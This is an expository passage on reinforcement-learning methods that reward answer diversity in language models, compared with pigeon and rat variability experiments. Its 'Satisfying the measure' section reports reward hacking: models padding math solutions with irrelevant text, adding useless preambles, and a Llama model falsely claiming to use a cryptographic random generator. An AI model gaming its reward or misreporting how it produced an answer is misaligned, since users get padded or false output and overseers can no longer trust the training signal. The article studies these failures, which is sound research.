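The small number ε limits the reward for very rare answers. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, one valid answer appears eight times and another appears once. The common answer receives 1/0.5 = 2 each time, or 16 in total. Without the limit, the rare answer would also receive 16. With ε = 0.2 it receives 5, so the reward only partly corrects for the difference in frequency.

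If training went on long enough without the limit, each answer's probability would become proportional to its reward. If two answers earned full reward and a third earned none, the model would give each of the first two half the time and never give the third. But if the third answer were mediocre and earned half the full reward, the model would give it a fifth of the time. The method therefore suits tasks where an answer is either valid or not.

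They argue that ordinary training inevitably causes collapse, even among equally good answers. This seems too strong. Once the errors are gone, no answer is better than average, so only chance differences between small groups could eliminate the rarer answer.

Their main experiment comes closer than most to measuring acceptable diversity directly. It uses HypoSpace, a set of reasoning puzzles that each have several valid answers, all of which a program can list. One task asks for arrangements of blocks that would look a certain way from above. Gemma 3 4B found 32 percent of the valid block arrangements after ordinary GRPO and 90 percent with the frequency correction. The figures were 16 and 44 percent on puzzles about cause and effect, and 10 and 61 percent on logical expressions.

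The method needs careful tuning. The 44 percent result came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε. Groups of four gave about 18 percent, barely better than GRPO, and one setting with groups of 32 gave 26 percent.

The researchers also used the correction in a program that designs drug-like molecules. With 10,000 evaluations, the number of different molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 5,695 to 7,371, and the number above 0.85 from 418 to 1,580. The scores came from simulations of binding and synthesis, so they don't show how many of the molecules would work as drugs.

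### How far the likeness to pigeons goes

The bonus for rare answers and the frequency correction resemble frequency-dependent schedules, in which a pigeon earns more for responses it has made less often. DARLING and the repetition penalty are closer to lag schedules, because they compare each response with a few others.

A lag schedule, however, compares a response with the animal's own recent responses, so an animal that remembers its last response can alternate. The model writes each answer in a group without access to the others, so it can't alternate. If it gives each of two answers half the time, it will often repeat itself by chance, and it can reduce this repetition only by spreading its probability over more answers. A mild within-group rule should therefore produce the random-like variety that pigeons showed only when the lag was too long to remember.

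Song and colleagues point out that a model could earn the historical bonus through a routine, filling each group with copies of whichever answer it had used least so far, much as Machado's pigeons settled into repeating patterns. They also note that a model could satisfy the repetition penalty without exploring anything new by giving the same eight different answers in every round. Both cases are hypothetical, and in practice each method improved variety within and across rounds to some extent.

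Their counts also never fade, unlike those in Denney and Neuringer's rat experiment. Under the historical bonus, an answer the model gave 100 times early on still counts as familiar at the end of training, so the bonus would do little to bring back a good answer the model had dropped.

Song and colleagues found that a penalty for repeated answers helped, whereas a bonus for answers that were unique in their group brought no meaningful improvement. On the easier problems, they also set the constant in the historical bonus to 1, which turned it into a pure penalty for familiar answers. This is weak support for Nergaard and Holth's view that lag schedules work by extinguishing repetition, because the penalty for repeated answers grows with each repetition while the unique-answer bonus is all or nothing, so the two differ in more than whether they reward or penalize.

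The model experiments also lack a good equivalent of the yoked control. The comparison they use, training on quality alone, changes both the amount and the pattern of reward. Giving the same bonuses to randomly chosen answers would be a closer match. If variety still rose, the cause would be noise in the reward rather than its dependence on variety.

### Separate modes and annotated data

Pigeons can learn to vary under one colored light and repeat themselves under another. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes a method called MoDA that gives a language model a similar signal. During training, six copies of each prompt begin with "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. The model answers all six, and each answer earns

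reward = quality + (gate × distance to the most similar other answer) − penalties

with weights that set the balance. The gate is 1 if the answer's quality passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a strange but poor answer gets no credit for being strange. The threshold lies somewhat above the worst of five answers that the original model gave to the same prompt. Using the most similar answer, and not the average, prevents five near-copies from benefiting from a single outlier.

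Users can include the role labels when they want variety and leave them out when they want one answer. With the labels, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 attempts, compared with 18 before training. One fixed answer for each of the six roles would have satisfied the rule, so the 40 shades show that answers also varied within roles. The semantic distance between answers to open-ended questions rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Without the labels, the model's average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 62.9 to 73.2 percent.

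The results were worse in other settings. When the task was to propose a future scientific paper, distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers became extremely varied, but its quality score on NoveltyBench dropped from 4.90 to 3.39.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, avoid rewards for variety altogether. They try to keep the variety a model picks up from its first training on ordinary text, in three steps:

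1. Another model labels each passage of the training text with its topic, setting, characters and so on. The new model learns to write the labels before the passage.
2. In fine-tuning, the example answers carry labels too. The model learns to write an answer that fits its labels, but the developers exclude the labels themselves from the training signal, so the model doesn't learn to prefer the narrower range of topics in the examples.
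3. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes a set of labels, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", and then a story to match.

The measure of story variety was the entropy of features such as genre, location and the main character's name. A base model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 8.56. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 6.88, while the annotated version scored 8.30, avoiding about 85 percent of that loss. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was practically the same, at 62.3 percent against 62.4.

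The main drawback is that developers have to annotate the text before the first stage of training. Adding labels only during fine-tuning left diversity much closer to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments stopped at fine-tuning, and preference training or reinforcement learning could change the labels again, so it remains unclear whether they would stay varied.

### Satisfying the measure

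When required to vary, Schwartz's students did so as little as they could. Language models do something similar when the measure of variety allows it. Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of the four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the model learned to add text after its solution that didn't change the solution itself. It commented on how hard the problem was or what it had learned, and sometimes wrote in another language. Pass@1 was slightly lower than with training for quality alone. On chat requests, the model averaged 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 with the classifier.

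Li and colleagues respond by measuring meaning, which helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama picked 53 four times when asked for a number between 1 and 100. After DARLING, it picked 53, 73, 67 and 53. It also added explanations, and in three of the four it attributed the number to a cryptographic random number generator it didn't have. When asked for one shop that sells leather wallets and told to skip the reasoning, it named Bellroy twice, with a different long justification each time. Li and colleagues count such differences in explanation as variety, but a user who wanted a short answer may well see them as padding.

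The other methods add more specific defenses. Song and colleagues let the update affect the reasoning but not the final answer, so that a model cannot collect bonuses just by changing the last line. MoDA subtracts reward for excessive length, for answering in the wrong language and for mentioning the role labels. One model trained with MoDA, GLM-4-9B, still began adding useless preambles. Removing them raised its quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.7 to 3.3, which remained below its score of 4.1 before training.

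Answers can also remain similar in ways the measure misses. When asked for a well-received book, the original Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. With MoDA, the six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night", counting *The Midnight Library*.

### Questions with one right answer

Some questions, such as Einstein's date of birth, have only one right answer, so variety is unwanted. When a program checks correctness, multiplying quality by diversity gives a wrong answer no reward, because its quality score is 0. Graded quality scores offer less protection. Suppose seven of eight answers give the right date and score 1 for quality, while the eighth gives a wrong date and scores 0.2. Each right answer differs from only one of the other seven, so its reward is 1 × 1/7, or about 0.14. The wrong answer differs from all seven, so its reward is 0.2 × 1, or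 0.2. Training would then favor the wrong answer.

The example above is made up, but the retest in *Forty Shades of Blue* gives some reason for concern. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, fell from 82 percent to 63 percent after one version of DARLING training and to 55 percent after another. But its scores on two other tests rose considerably, so the drop may have a cause other than lost knowledge, such as a change in how the model formatted its answers.

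MoDA leaves the choice to the user, who then has to know whether a question has one right answer or several. This may not be obvious for a medical question, for example. MoDA's higher scores without role labels suggest that training for variety needn't damage single answers.

### Who decides what counts as different

Each method depends on a judgment about which differences between answers matter. Li and colleagues relied on people who had judged whether a second answer added anything new to the first. Their classifier agreed with those people on 78 percent of new pairs. For mathematics, they asked a language model, rather than people, whether two solutions used different strategies. Song and colleagues count two solutions as the same if they reach the same final number.

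Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the model's own internal activity instead. They average the numbers in its last layer over an answer to get a vector h, and compute

novelty = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

where Σ summarizes the vectors of all the answers in the group. The result is large when h points in a direction that the other answers hardly cover. The researchers add a multiple of it to the reward for correctness. On the AIME 2024 competition, a Qwen model trained this way needed 80 attempts to match what the GRPO version achieved in 256, and it no longer fell behind the original model at large numbers of attempts. This removes the need for human labels, but two answers now count as different if the model happens to represent them differently, whether or not a reader would care.

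The choice matters because variety tends to survive only in the features the rule counts. Sinha and colleagues trained an agent on a grid with two equally good destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. With ordinary training, the agent soon went almost exclusively to the first. With the frequency correction, which didn't count paths, it kept visiting both but used only a few of the paths to each. Similarly, Kinloch and colleagues' volunteers drew increasingly uniform rectangles when size had no effect on their points.
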